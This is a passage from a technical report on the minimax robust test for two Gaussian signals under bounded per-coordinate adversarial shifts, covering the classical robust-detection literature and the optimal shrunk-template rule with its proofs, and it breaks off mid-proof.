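# The minimax test for two Gaussian signals under bounded adversarial shifts, and its use as a benchmark for robust classifiers

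## The decision problem and the attack

A hypothesis test is a rule for deciding which of several possible sources produced a noisy observation. A radio receiver uses one to decide whether the sender transmitted a 0 or a 1, and a program that sorts handwritten digits into 3s and 7s solves the same kind of problem. If random noise is the only obstacle, classical statistics provides the best possible rule. In research on the security of machine learning, there is also an adversary who alters the observation, within some limit, to cause a wrong decision.

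The best defence against such an adversary usually can't be found, but one small version of the problem has been solved completely. It has two known signals of opposite sign, Gaussian noise, and an adversary who may shift each coordinate of the observation by up to a fixed amount. *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport* (Bhagoji, Cullina and Mittal, 2019) derives an exact minimax rule for it, which has the lowest possible error against the worst attack. The problem is therefore a useful benchmark for defences without such a guarantee.

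### The model

The observation X is a list of d numbers, its coordinates. They might be successive samples of a radio signal or the pixel values of an image. There are two classes, and the observation has one of two forms:

X = μ + e + N under the plus class

X = −μ + e + N under the minus class

The template μ (mu) is a fixed vector that the observer and the adversary both know. The coordinates of the noise N are independent Gaussian values with mean zero and standard deviation σ (sigma). The adversary chooses the shift e, whose coordinates must each lie between −ε and ε, where ε (epsilon) is the attack budget. The adversary knows the true class and the observer's rule. The observer sees only X and has equal priors, meaning that it considers the two classes equally likely before seeing X.

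Any two signal vectors μ₀ and μ₁ can be reduced to the case of opposite signs by subtracting their midpoint from the observation. Half their difference is then the template. *Generalized Likelihood Ratio Test for Adversarially Robust Hypothesis Testing* (Puranik, Madhow and Pedarsani, 2021) uses this change of coordinates to extend results from the symmetric problem to the general one.

This report uses three measures of a vector's size. The l1 norm, ‖v‖₁, is the sum of the absolute values of the coordinates. The l2 norm, ‖v‖₂, is the ordinary length, the square root of the sum of squares. The l-infinity norm is the largest absolute value of any coordinate. For the vector (3, −4), these norms are 7, 5 and 4. The adversary is limited by a bound on the l-infinity norm of e.

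*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) gives a reason from digital imaging for limiting the adversary in this way. Many image formats store a pixel in 8 bits and so discard any difference smaller than 1/255 of the brightness range. A sensible classifier should not change its answer when every pixel moves by less than the format can record. But because this limit applies to each coordinate separately, the adversary can still move all of them at once, and most of what follows comes from that.

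### The clean rule

Suppose first that there is no attack, so e = 0. Any decision rule splits the space of observations into a region where the observer answers "plus" and one where the answer is "minus". The error probability is the chance that the observation lands in the wrong region, averaged over the two classes.

To minimise the error probability, the observer should choose the class with the higher density at each point. Answering "plus" at a point x adds half the minus class's density there to the error probability, while answering "minus" adds half the plus class's density. The density of a class at the observed point is called its likelihood, so the observer should answer "plus" when the likelihood ratio, the plus density divided by the minus density, exceeds 1.

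For Gaussian noise the density of the plus class at x is proportional to exp(−‖x − μ‖₂²/2σ²), and the density of the minus class has x + μ in place of x − μ. Dividing one by the other cancels the squares of x and of μ, and what remains is

likelihood ratio = exp(2 μ·x / σ²)

where μ·x is the dot product: multiply the vectors coordinate by coordinate and add up. This exceeds 1 exactly when μ·x is positive. The clean rule therefore has two equivalent descriptions. It picks the class whose mean is nearer to the observation, and it picks the class by the sign of μ·X. In the latter form it is plainly linear, a weighted sum of the coordinates with the template as the weights. Unequal priors would not change this. Dobriban, Hassani and colleagues (2020), in *Provable tradeoffs in adversarially robust classification*, write out the case σ = 1, and there the observer compares the same sum with half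 the logarithm of the prior odds of minus against plus, where equal priors give zero.

The error of the clean rule follows from the distribution of that sum. Under the plus class, μ·X equals ‖μ‖₂² + μ·N. The noise term μ·N is itself Gaussian, with mean zero and standard deviation σ‖μ‖₂. The observer errs when the noise drags the sum below zero, which takes a deviation of ‖μ‖₂² in the wrong direction, or ‖μ‖₂/σ standard deviations. Write Q(x) for the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds x, so that Q(0) is one half, Q(1) about 16%, Q(2) about 2.3%, and Q(−x) = 1 − Q(x). Then

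error of the clean rule without an attack = Q(‖μ‖₂/σ)

and by symmetry the minus class gives the same figure. Only the length of the template enters. A template with one large coordinate and a template of the same length spread thinly over a thousand coordinates are equally easy to recognise through noise. Under attack they are not.

### What the adversary knows, and what minimax asks

When an adversary is present, the observer judges a rule by its robust error, which is the probability of drawing a class and noise for which at least one allowed shift leads to a wrong answer. A minimax rule has the lowest robust error that any rule can achieve, and this value is called the optimal robust error. The rule is called minimax because the adversary maximises the error of whatever rule is in place, and the observer chooses the rule that minimises this maximum.

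This definition gives the adversary a lot of information. In the set-up of Bhagoji and colleagues, the adversary receives a complete example with its label and replaces the example with one from a small neighbourhood around it. Puranik and colleagues distinguish this noise-aware adversary, which has seen the noise, from a noise-agnostic one, which knows the true class but must choose a shift before the noise is drawn. They observe that classical hypothesis testing traditionally uses strategies that do not depend on the noise. An attacker on a machine learning system typically has the image itself, so the noise-aware assumption is more realistic there.

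A noise-aware adversary can ignore what it knows about the noise, so it does at least as much damage as a noise-agnostic one, and it can do considerably more. Suppose a single coordinate has σ = 1 and three possible signals, one of them zero, and the observer answers "zero" whenever the observation falls between −2 and 2. The true signal is zero and the budget is 1. A noise-aware adversary sees the noise and pushes further in the same direction, so it succeeds whenever the noise exceeds 1 in size, about 32% of the time. A noise-agnostic adversary has to pick a direction in advance and succeeds about 16% of the time. The next derivation shows why this gap disappears for two classes and a linear rule.

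The argument that produced the clean rule also fails under attack. It chose the best answer at each point separately, but robust error can't be minimised that way, because the observer's answer at x affects every original observation that the adversary could move to x. Dobriban and colleagues give an example with three classes on a line, centred at −μ, 0 and μ, where the middle class supplies 30% of the observations and the outer ones 35% each. Without an attack, the best rule reserves an interval around zero for the middle class, but under attack a rule that never answers "middle" has lower robust error. The reason is easiest to see when the interval is narrower than 2ε. The adversary can then push every middle-class observation out of the interval, so reserving it prevents no errors on that class, and it lets the adversary cause errors on the outer classes by pushing their observations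 in.

So even with two Gaussian classes, it is not obvious that the best rule under attack is linear. But we can immediately calculate how badly any given linear rule performs under attack.

### The worst shift against a linear rule

Let the observer use any vector of weights w, and answer according to the sign of w·X. Under the plus class,

w·X = w·μ + w·e + w·N

and the adversary controls only the middle term. It wants w·e as negative as possible. That term is a sum with one product per coordinate, and the budget applies to each coordinate on its own, so the adversary can minimise each product separately. Where the weight is positive the best choice is −ε, and where it is negative the best choice is +ε. In short, e = −ε sign(w), with every coordinate at the full budget and against the sign of its weight. Each product then equals −ε times the absolute weight, and the total is −ε‖w‖₁. (Hölder's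 inequality, which bounds a dot product by the l1 norm of one vector times the l-infinity norm of the other, confirms that no allowed shift does better.) Under the minus class the adversary reverses every sign.

The noise is a separate term in the sum, so the same shift lowers the sum the most whatever value the noise takes. A noise-aware adversary therefore gains nothing over a noise-agnostic one, as Puranik and colleagues point out for both the clean rule and the minimax rule.

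After the attack the weighted sum has mean w·μ − ε‖w‖₁ and still has standard deviation σ‖w‖₂. Hence

robust error of a linear rule w = Q( (w·μ − ε‖w‖₁) / (σ‖w‖₂) )

Bhagoji and colleagues obtain a more general version for correlated noise and other shapes of attack budget, though their printed formula has the sign inside Q reversed. The attack shifts the centre of the distribution without changing its spread. Setting w = μ gives the robust error of the clean rule, Q((‖μ‖₂ − ε‖μ‖₁/‖μ‖₂)/σ).

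Goodfellow and colleagues used the shift against the signs of the weights to explain why classifiers are so easy to fool. If the weights have average size m, shifting each of n coordinates by ε changes the weighted sum by εmn. For a fixed ε, this change grows in proportion to n, so many changes too small to notice add up to a large change in the output. They tried the attack on a linear classifier that they had fitted by logistic regression to the 3s and 7s in MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. Shifting every pixel by 0.25, on a scale where blank is 0 and full ink is 1, raised the error rate from 1.6% to 99%, although a person can still read the altered digits.

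### An example with ten coordinates

Puranik and colleagues use a problem small enough to check by hand. The first of the template's ten coordinates is 2, and the other nine are 0.5. The noise has standard deviation 0.5, and the attack budget is 1.

The squared length of the template is 4 + 9 × 0.25 = 6.25, so its length is 2.5, which is five standard deviations of the noise. Without an attack, the clean rule errs with probability Q(5), about 3 in 10 million. An observer who looked only at the first coordinate would err with probability Q(4), about 3 in 100,000, so the nine weak coordinates reduce the error roughly a hundredfold.

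Now the attack. The l1 norm of the template is 2 + 4.5 = 6.5. At full budget the mean of the weighted sum falls from 6.25 to 6.25 − 6.5 = −0.25, and its standard deviation is 0.5 × 2.5 = 1.25. The robust error is Q(−0.2), about 58%. The observer would do better by tossing a coin. It helps to see where the loss comes from:

| Contribution to the mean of μ·X, plus class | First coordinate | Each weak coordinate | All ten |
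|---|---|---|---|
| Without an attack | 4 | 0.25 | 6.25 |
| Change under the full attack | −2 | −0.5 | −6.5 |
| After the attack | 2 | −0.25 | −0.25 |

The attack halves the first coordinate's contribution, which still counts towards the right class. It also reverses the sign of each of the nine weak coordinates' contributions without changing their size, so these now count towards the wrong class.

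Under the plus class, the attack moves the mean of the observation from (2, 0.5, …, 0.5) to (1, −0.5, …, −0.5). In the nine weak coordinates, the shifted mean equals the minus class's mean before any attack. It lies at distance 3 from −μ and about 3.16 from μ. The clean rule picks the class with the nearer mean, so it assigns the shifted mean to the minus class.

Nearly all of the increase in error comes from the choice of signs. If each coordinate still moves by a full unit but a fair coin decides the direction, the clean rule's error, averaged over all sign patterns, is about 0.7%. That is far above the 3 in 10 million without a shift, but far below the 58% under the attack. Goodfellow and colleagues make a related argument that adding zero-mean random noise to the training examples is a very inefficient way to protect a classifier, because the dot product of such noise with any fixed vector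 is zero on average.

### Why concentrated signals are harder to attack

How large a shift does the adversary need before the clean rule is no better than chance? The error reaches one half when the mean of the weighted sum reaches zero, which happens at

shift at which the clean rule falls to chance = ‖μ‖₂² / ‖μ‖₁

In the example this is 6.25/6.5, about 0.96. The same number can be derived from a single observation. The textbook *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) gives a formula for the shift that changes the weighted sum w·x of a given observation x to −w·x. This shift has size 2|w·x|/‖w‖₁ in every coordinate, with suitable signs. Half of it brings the sum to zero, and setting w = x = μ in the halved formula gives the threshold.

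The threshold is the mean size of the template's coordinates, with each coordinate weighted in proportion to its size. It can never exceed the largest coordinate, and adding a small coordinate to the template lowers it. Puranik, Madhow and Pedarsani (2020), in *Adversarially Robust Classification Based on GLRT*, conclude from this that a sparse signal, one with few coordinates of appreciable size, helps robustness.

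To see how much it helps, hold the length of the template at 2.5 and the noise at 0.5, so that the clean rule errs 3 times in 10 million without an attack in every case, and vary only how the signal is spread:

| Template | l1 norm | Shift at which the clean rule falls to chance | Robust error at ε = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 in one coordinate, 0 in nine | 2.5 | 2.5 | 0.13% |
| 2 in one coordinate, 0.5 in nine | 6.5 | 0.96 | 58% |
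| 0.79 in all ten | 7.9 | 0.79 | 91% |

Noise in different coordinates partly cancels, so the strength of a signal against noise grows with its l2 norm. The adversary's shifts add up without cancelling, so their total effect grows with the l1 norm. For a template of fixed length, the l1 norm is smallest when one coordinate holds everything and largest when all d coordinates are equal, where it is √d times the length, so the contrast can be extreme in high dimension. For example, if the template has 10,000 coordinates of 0.1 each and the noise has standard deviation 1, the clean rule's error without an attack is Q(10), less than one in 10²². A shift of 0.1 per coordinate, a tenth of the noise's standard deviation, raises the error to 1/2, and a shift of 0.2 raises it to nearly 1.

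In that last case, a shift of 0.1 moves the means of both classes to zero, and no rule can tell them apart. In the ten-coordinate example, by contrast, a shift of 0.96 reduces the clean rule to chance, but the first coordinate still has a mean of about 1.04 under one class and −1.04 under the other, each more than two standard deviations of the noise away from zero. The observation still separates the classes quite well, and the clean rule loses that information by giving weight to nine coordinates whose means the adversary has reversed in sign.

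## Minimax tests in statistics and signal detection, 1965 to 2017

Statisticians and radio engineers were designing tests for the worst case decades before anyone attacked an image classifier. They worried mostly about having the wrong model of the noise, but they set up the problem the same way, by listing what could go wrong and looking for the rule that does best against the worst item on the list.

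### Huber's clipped likelihood ratio

Fauß, Zoubir and Poor (2021), in their survey *Minimax Robust Detection*, date the start of the field to Huber (1965), *A Robust Version of the Probability Ratio Test*. Huber started from a weakness of the likelihood ratio. When an observer has several independent readings, their joint likelihood ratio is the product of the individual ratios, so one factor that is enormous or close to zero can override all the others.

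Suppose there are ten readings, each with mean 1 under the plus class and −1 under the minus class, and noise of standard deviation 1. The logarithm of each factor is then twice the reading. If nine readings equal 1 and a faulty instrument gives −20 for the tenth, the logarithms add up to 18 − 40 = −22, and the observer answers "minus" despite the nine good readings. Huber clipped each factor, raising it to a fixed number c′ if it was below c′ and lowering it to a larger number c″ if it was above c″. If these limits keep each logarithm between −3 and 3, the faulty reading contributes −3, the sum is 15, and the observer answers "plus".

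Huber proved that this test is minimax when the true distribution under each class lies in a neighbourhood of the nominal distribution, the one the observer assumes. He gave two kinds of neighbourhood for which this holds, which *Asymptotically Minimax Robust Hypothesis Testing* (2017) identifies as contamination and total variation. Under contamination, a fraction 1 − δ of the readings follow the nominal distribution and the rest may follow any distribution. A total variation neighbourhood contains every distribution that gives each event a probability within a fixed amount of its nominal probability.

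The proof depends on a least favourable pair of distributions, one from each neighbourhood, such that the best test between them does at least as well on every other pair. No other test has a lower error on the least favourable pair, and this test's own error is highest there, so it is minimax. The observer therefore only has to find the pair and compute its likelihood ratio. Fauß and colleagues point out that the resulting test is no more complicated than an ordinary one and can often replace it directly.

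Under contamination, the pair leads to clipping. To make minus-class readings look like plus-class ones, an adversary should place the contamination where the nominal ratio of plus to minus density is highest. This raises the minus density there, and the adversary spreads the contamination so that the ratio falls to a common ceiling, c″. Under the plus class, the adversary adds contamination where the ratio is lowest, which raises the ratio to a floor, c′. Everywhere else both densities shrink by the same factor, 1 − δ, so their ratio is unchanged. The new ratio is therefore the nominal one clipped at c′ and c″, and δ determines the two limits.

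Later work covered more kinds of neighbourhood. Fauß and colleagues report that Huber and Volker Strassen gave a general condition in 1973 for when a least favourable pair exists, and that the field was most productive from the late 1970s to the early 1990s. In 1981, *Robust hypothesis testing for bounded classes of probability densities* found the pair for densities known only to lie between an upper and a lower bound. Research continues with Saha and Ramdas (2024), who extend Huber's test to hypotheses that each contain many distributions in *Huber-robust likelihood ratio tests for composite nulls and alternatives*.

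### Levy's flattened ratio

Clipping limits the influence of the most extreme readings, but a different neighbourhood can lead to almost the opposite treatment of them. Levy (2007), in *Robust hypothesis testing with a relative entropy tolerance*, kept Huber's set-up but measured the distance between the true and nominal densities by relative entropy. Relative entropy is the average, over readings from the true density, of the logarithm of the ratio of the true density to the nominal one. It is zero only when the two densities agree.

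Under this measure, placing probability where the nominal density is tiny uses up a lot of the tolerance, so the adversary can't create many outliers. Levy argued that Huber's neighbourhoods suit models built from data with outliers, while relative entropy suits models that come from physical reasoning and have a few estimated parameters.

Levy solved the problem for a single reading, assuming that the two nominal densities are mirror images of each other and that the nominal likelihood ratio increases with the reading. The least favourable ratio depends on one number ℓ greater than 1. Where the nominal ratio lies between 1/ℓ and ℓ, the evidence is already weak and the adversary makes the two classes identical, so the least favourable ratio is exactly 1. Above that range it is the nominal ratio divided by ℓ, and below it the nominal ratio multiplied by ℓ.

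A ratio of 1 favours neither class, so in the flat region the observer chooses at random, with probabilities that depend on the reading. Levy worked through an example with Gaussian densities of mean 1 and −1, standard deviation 1 and a tolerance of 0.1. The flat region runs from −0.608 to 0.608, and the chance of answering "plus" rises evenly across it from 0 to 1. At a reading of 0.3, the observer answers "plus" about 75% of the time. Levy's formula gives a worst-case error of about 32%, against 16% when the nominal model is correct. He called the loss of performance "rather spectacular", but added that milder errors in the model would cause a smaller loss.

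*Asymptotically Minimax Robust Hypothesis Testing* points out that Levy's test does not remain minimax when the observer simply multiplies the likelihood ratios of several readings, because multiplying them discards the information in the coin's bias. Huber's test remains minimax for any number of independent readings.

### Why these tests do not stop a bounded shift

Huber and Levy both limit how far the adversary may change a probability distribution. Fauß and colleagues make this a defining feature of robust detection, which in their account concerns the similarity of distributions and has no built-in notion of a good or bad observation. An attack budget ε instead limits the change to each observation. The adversary may alter every coordinate of every observation by up to ε, whereas a contaminating adversary leaves most observations alone and may change the rest by any amount.

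The adversary acts on the true class in both threats, so knowledge of the class does not distinguish them. In Levy's case, the least favourable noise leans to the right under the minus class and to the left under the plus class.

In the ten-coordinate example, with its one strong coordinate and nine weak ones, clipping is the wrong protection. Under the plus class and the full attack, the strong coordinate adds 16 on average to the log-likelihood ratio, and each weak coordinate adds −2. If the observer clips each coordinate's contribution to between −3 and 3, the strong coordinate can add at most 3, while the weak ones still add about −1.6 each on average. The robust error rises from 58% to about 99% because clipping limits the most influential coordinate, which here is the only one that still favours the right class.

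Could the observer use Levy's kind of neighbourhood and simply make it large enough to include the attack? In this example that leaves nothing to test. Moving the mean of a Gaussian by a vector e costs a relative entropy of ‖e‖₂²/2σ², which is 20 for a shift of 1 in all ten coordinates. Pure noise with mean zero is at a relative entropy of only 12.5 from either class. A neighbourhood that includes the attack therefore includes pure noise under both classes, and no rule can then guarantee to beat a coin toss. Yet an observer who looks only at the first coordinate has a robust error of Q(2), about 2.3%. Relative entropy adds up the changes in all the coordinates, so the neighbourhood contains far worse distributions than the adversary can produce. (Later work does treat the bounded attack as a neighbourhood of distributions, but with a distance that depends on how far each observation moves.)

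### Robust matched filters

Engineers working on receivers came closer to the present problem because they considered errors in the signal as well as in the noise. A matched filter is a weighted sum of the received samples, with weights that maximise the signal-to-noise ratio, which is the square of the signal's contribution to the sum divided by the variance of the noise's contribution. In white noise, where the noise terms are independent and have equal variance, the best weights are proportional to the signal, so the clean rule is a matched filter followed by a check of the sign.

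Verdú and Poor (1983), in *Minimax Robust Discrete-Time Matched Filters*, studied how to design a filter when the signal is not known exactly, for instance because the channel has distorted it. They sought a fixed filter with the best worst-case performance when the mean-absolute, mean-square or maximum-absolute distortion is bounded, and they also allowed for uncertainty about the noise correlations.

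A maximum-absolute bound limits the distortion of each sample separately, just as the l-infinity norm does. Let the true signal be μ + e, with every coordinate of e between −ε and ε, and let the noise be white. As in the attack on a linear rule, the worst distortion lowers the signal's contribution w·μ by ε‖w‖₁. Hence

worst-case signal-to-noise ratio = (w·μ − ε‖w‖₁)² / (σ²‖w‖₂²)

as long as w·μ exceeds ε‖w‖₁. Otherwise some allowed distortion cancels the signal's contribution completely, and the worst-case ratio is zero.

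The square root of this expression is the quantity inside Q in the robust error of a linear rule. Since Q falls as its argument rises, the filter with the highest worst-case signal-to-noise ratio is also the linear rule with the lowest robust error, provided that some filter keeps the ratio above zero. So in 1983 engineers had posed the problem of finding the best linear defence against an l-infinity attack, though without an attacker in mind. But a matched filter is linear by definition, so solving the filter problem doesn't show whether a nonlinear rule could do better.

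### The closest pair of means

A general theorem rules out better nonlinear tests, at least when the distortion is fixed in advance. Goldenshluger, Juditsky and Nemirovski (2016), in *Hypotheses testing by convex optimization*, consider a Gaussian observation with an unknown mean. The mean lies in a set A under one hypothesis and in a set B under the other. The two sets do not overlap, and both are closed, bounded and convex. A set is convex if the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it.

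For white noise the recipe is short. Find the point a in A and the point b in B that are closest to each other, and run the ordinary test between those two means, choosing the nearer one. The boundary between the two answers is the hyperplane halfway between a and b, at right angles to the line that joins them. For any mean in either set the probability of error is at most

Q(‖a − b‖₂ / 2σ)

and no test can guarantee less.

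The worst case occurs at the closest pair, a and b. All of A lies on or beyond the hyperplane through a that is parallel to the boundary. If some point of A lay on the side nearer B, the whole segment from a to that point would belong to A by convexity, and a small step along it would lead closer to b. This is impossible because a is already the closest point. Every mean in A is therefore at least as far from the boundary as a is. The test is linear, so its error depends only on that distance and is highest at a. The same argument places the worst mean of B at b.

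This proves the guarantee. The other half of the claim holds because any competing test must also distinguish the means a and b. The nearest-mean test has the lowest possible average error for two known Gaussian means, so no competitor can have a smaller error under both hypotheses. The test and the pair (a, b) therefore form a saddle point, and a and b play the same role as Huber's least favourable pair.

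This applies to the distorted signals of the previous section. The plus set contains every sum of μ and an allowed distortion, and the minus set is its mirror image, so the closest points are the shortest vector in the plus set and its negative. That shortest vector gives the weights of the best test. For the ten-coordinate template with noise of 0.5, the three kinds of limit give the following results.

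| Limit on the distortion | Shortest mean in the plus set | Lowest worst-case error |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute values add up to at most 1 | 1, then 0.5 nine times | 0.016% |
| Length at most 1 | 1.2, then 0.3 nine times | 0.13% |
| Each coordinate at most 1 | 1, then 0 nine times | 2.3% |

When the limit is on the sum, the most damaging distortion falls entirely on the largest coordinate, and the best weights cap that coordinate. When the limit is on the length, the best weights keep their original proportions, so the clean rule is already the best defence. In the l-infinity case, shown in the last row, the best weights are the template with every coordinate moved towards zero by ε, and coordinates of size ε or less set to zero.

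If the sets of possible means are not convex, the test between a closest pair can fail badly. Suppose that a single reading has mean 0 under one hypothesis and either 3 or −3 under the other, with noise of standard deviation 1. The means 0 and 3 form a closest pair, and the test between them has its boundary at 1.5. When the true mean is −3, this test almost always selects the hypothesis that the mean is 0.

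The answer is exact because the noise is Gaussian. Goldenshluger and colleagues also treat other observations, such as Poisson counts, but for those they prove only that their test is nearly optimal. If some test can separate the two hardest distributions with an average error of 1%, their general bound limits their own test's error to about 20%.

Goldenshluger and colleagues do not claim the theorem as their own. They call the Gaussian result "almost self-evident" and write that it seems to have first appeared in the work of Marat Burnashev. Burnašev (1979), in *On the minimax detection of imperfectly known signal*, studied how to tell pure noise from noise plus a signal that could be any member of a known set, and showed that a reduced set can very often replace the full one. Burnashev (2018), in *On Detection of Gaussian Stochactic Vectors*, attributed the simple form of one of his reduced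 sets to the convexity properties of shifted Gaussian distributions. He knew of no similar properties for Gaussian signals with unknown variances. He also explained that reducing the set to a single point is valuable because the observer otherwise generally has to find the least favourable probability distribution over the whole set, which is possible only in special cases.

### Fixed means and an adversary who sees the noise

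By 1979, the theorem covered l-infinity attacks in which the mean is fixed before the noise arrives. The sets of possible means are boxes around μ and −μ, which are convex, and the closest pair of means is easy to find. The theorem does not cover a noise-aware adversary, who can vary the shift from one observation to the next, so that the attacked observation need not be Gaussian.

The worst-case error and the robust error can differ greatly. For a single coordinate with template 2, noise of standard deviation 0.5 and a budget of 1, the rule that answers by the sign of the observation has a worst-case error of 2.3%. Suppose the rule is changed to give the opposite answer in strips 0.001 wide, centred at ±0.5, ±1.5, ±2.5 and so on. Against any fixed mean, an observation lands in a strip only about once in a thousand times, so the worst-case error rises to only about 2.4%. But every observation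 is within half a unit of a strip, so a noise-aware adversary can always push it into one if the answer would otherwise be right, which makes the robust error 100%.

The theorem's lower bound still holds against this stronger adversary. The adversary can still use the fixed shifts that lead to the closest pair, so no rule can have a robust error below Q(‖a − b‖₂/2σ). The theorem does not guarantee that some rule achieves this error when the shift may depend on the noise. That guarantee requires the separate fact that seeing the noise gives the adversary no advantage against a linear rule.

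## The minimax rule and its proof, 2018 to 2019

Adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to make a trained classifier fail, prompted interest in adversaries who see the noise. Researchers proposed many defences, and stronger attacks soon defeated most of them. It was unclear whether the defences were badly designed or the task was too hard, so some researchers turned to models they could analyse mathematically.

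### Two simple models of adversarial examples

In *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) trained a neural network on attacked images from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs. The network learned to classify attacked versions of its training images almost perfectly, but it classified only 47% of attacked test images correctly. To find out whether a shortage of data could explain this gap, they studied two Gaussian classes with means of opposite sign under an l-infinity attack. This is the decision problem described above, except that the learner has to estimate the template from examples. They argued that a simple model is enough to prove an impossibility result, because any richer problem that can reproduce it is at least as hard.

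In the proof, the learner's best prediction after seeing some examples is that a new observation is Gaussian around some vector m in the plus class and around −m in the minus class. If every coordinate of m is at most ε in absolute value, the adversary can subtract m from every plus-class observation and add it to every minus-class one. Both classes then have the same distribution, so every classifier is wrong half the time.

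In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) tried to explain why training a network to resist attacks often makes it less accurate on unaltered images. In their model, each example has one strong feature, which equals the label (+1 or −1) with a probability of, say, 95%. It also has d weak features, each Gaussian with standard deviation 1 and a small mean, which is η for one label and −η for the other. If η is at least 3/√d, the average of the weak features gives the right label more than 99% of the time. But shifting each weak feature by 2η can give it the other label's mean, and the average is then right less than 1% of the time.

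A better classifier can't avoid the problem. Under attack, a plus example usually has a strong feature of +1 and weak features typical of the minus class. An unaltered minus example looks the same in the 5% of cases where its strong feature is wrong. A classifier that is nearly perfect without an attack must label most such inputs minus, so it fails on most attacked plus examples. Tsipras and colleagues proved that a classifier with an error of δ on unaltered data has an accuracy of at most 19δ under attack. A classifier that is 99% accurate on unaltered data is therefore at most 19% accurate under attack.

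Neither paper gives the lowest robust error for a known template at every budget. The attack by Schmidt and colleagues, for instance, covers only the case where the adversary can make the two classes identical. Bhagoji and colleagues solved the cases where the attack makes the classes harder to tell apart without making them identical.

### The rule and its error

The solution uses the shrunk template g(μ), which is the template with every coordinate moved towards zero by ε and stopped at zero:

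g(μ)ᵢ = sign(μᵢ) · max(|μᵢ| − ε, 0)

The minimax rule answers "plus" when g(μ)·X is positive and "minus" when it is negative. Its robust error, which no other rule can beat, is

optimal robust error = Q(‖g(μ)‖₂ / σ)

This is the clean rule's error without an attack, with the template replaced by its shrunk version. The weights depend on the attack budget but not on the noise level σ, so an observer can apply the rule without knowing σ.

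In the ten-coordinate example, the template has one coordinate of 2 and nine of 0.5, the noise is 0.5, and the budget is 1. The shrunk template is 1 in the first coordinate and 0 in the others, so the minimax rule uses only the sign of the first coordinate. Its robust error is Q(2), about 2.3%, compared with 58% for the clean rule.

Bhagoji and colleagues derived the error and showed that a linear classifier attains it. The notation g comes from Puranik and colleagues, who call the function a "double-sided ReLU", after the ReLU function common in neural networks. For two arbitrary means μ₀ and μ₁, the earlier change of coordinates gives the weights g((μ₀ − μ₁)/2).

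### An elementary proof

Suppose for now that at least one coordinate of the template is larger than ε in size, so that g(μ) is not zero. For a linear rule with weights w, the robust error is

Q( (w·μ − ε‖w‖₁) / (σ‖w‖₂) )

as derived earlier from the worst shift. Put w = g(μ). Coordinates of size ε or less have weight zero and drop out. Each of the others adds |g(μ)ᵢ| · |μᵢ| to w·μ, and the attack takes away ε|g(μ)ᵢ|. What remains is |g(μ)ᵢ| · (|μᵢ| − ε), which is the square of g(μ)ᵢ. The numerator is therefore ‖g(μ)‖₂², and dividing by σ‖g(μ)‖₂ gives the stated error.

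To see that no other linear rule does better, let z = μ − g(μ) be the part of the template that shrinking removes. Where a coordinate of the template has size ε or less, z contains all of it. Elsewhere z contains ε, with the template's sign. In the example z is 1 in the first coordinate and 0.5 in the other nine. Since no coordinate of z is larger than ε in size, w·z is at most ε‖w‖₁ for any weights w. Hence

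w·μ − ε‖w‖₁ ≤ w·μ − w·z = w·g(μ) ≤ ‖w‖₂ ‖g(μ)‖₂

The last step uses the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, by which a dot product never exceeds the product of the two vectors' lengths. Dividing by σ‖w‖₂ shows that the quantity inside Q is at most ‖g(μ)‖₂/σ for every linear rule. Q is decreasing, so every linear rule has robust error at least Q(‖g(μ)‖₂/σ).

This leaves nonlinear rules, for which there is no such formula. But the adversary has an attack that limits all rules at once. The vector z is within the budget, so the adversary may subtract it from every plus-class observation and add it to every minus-class one. The observer then receives

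X = g(μ) + N under the plus class

X = −g(μ) + N under the minus class

This is the original problem without an attack and with g(μ) as the template. The best possible test for it, among tests of any kind, is the clean rule for that template, and its error is Q(‖g(μ)‖₂/σ). So every rule errs at least this often against this one attack, and its worst case can't be any better. (The closest-points theorem from signal detection gives the same bound.)

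The result holds whether or not the adversary sees the noise. Subtracting z doesn't require knowing the noise, and seeing the noise gives the adversary no advantage against a linear rule.

The argument also shows that the minimax rule is unique, up to changes on a set of observations with probability zero. Any minimax rule must reach the lowest possible error against the attack by z. For two Gaussian classes with means g(μ) and −g(μ), only the test given by the sign of g(μ)·X does so, up to such changes.

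### The proof by optimal transport

Bhagoji and colleagues give a longer argument because they want a result for any two distributions, not only Gaussian ones. They start with an observation x from the plus class and an observation x′ from the minus class, and call the pair adversarially indistinguishable if the adversary can move both to the same point. With an l-infinity budget of ε, this means that x and x′ differ by at most 2ε in every coordinate. Any answer the classifier gives at the shared point is wrong for one of the two observations.

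A small example shows how this leads to a bound. Suppose the observations lie on a line, the budget is 1, and there are six equally likely observations. The plus class has observations at 1, 4 and 9, and the minus class has them at −6, 0 and 2. Two observations of opposite class are indistinguishable if they are at most 2 apart. We can form two separate indistinguishable pairs by matching 1 with 0 and 4 with 2, whereas matching 1 with 2 would leave no second pair. Every classifier must fail on at least one member of each pair, so the optimal robust error is at least 2/6. Classifying values above 2 as plus and the rest as minus fails only on the plus observation at 1 and the minus observation at 2, so the optimal robust error is exactly 2/6.

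For continuous distributions, the pairing becomes a problem of optimal transport, which studies how to turn one distribution into another at the lowest cost. A coupling is a method of drawing x and x′ together so that each follows the distribution of its own class. An indistinguishable pair has cost 0, and any other pair has cost 1. The transport cost C is the lowest average cost over all couplings. In the example with six observations, C is 1/3 because only one of the three pairs in the best pairing, 9 with −6, has cost 1.

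Theorem 1 of Bhagoji and colleagues states that

C = 1 − 2 × optimal robust error

where the classifier may be any measurable function, and some classifier attains the optimum. The neighbourhoods from which the adversary chooses must satisfy a mild continuity condition, and l-infinity budgets do.

One direction of the proof is short. Count 1 for an observation that the classifier gets right whatever the adversary does, and 0 otherwise. For a pair (x, x′), add the two counts and subtract 1. The result is at most 0 if the pair is indistinguishable, since the classifier can't be safe on both, and at most 1 otherwise. It is therefore never more than the charge for that pair. Now average over a coupling. The counts average to the classifier's robust accuracy in each class, and their sum minus 1 equals 1 − 2 × robust error. So for every classifier and every coupling,

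1 − 2 × robust error ≤ average charge

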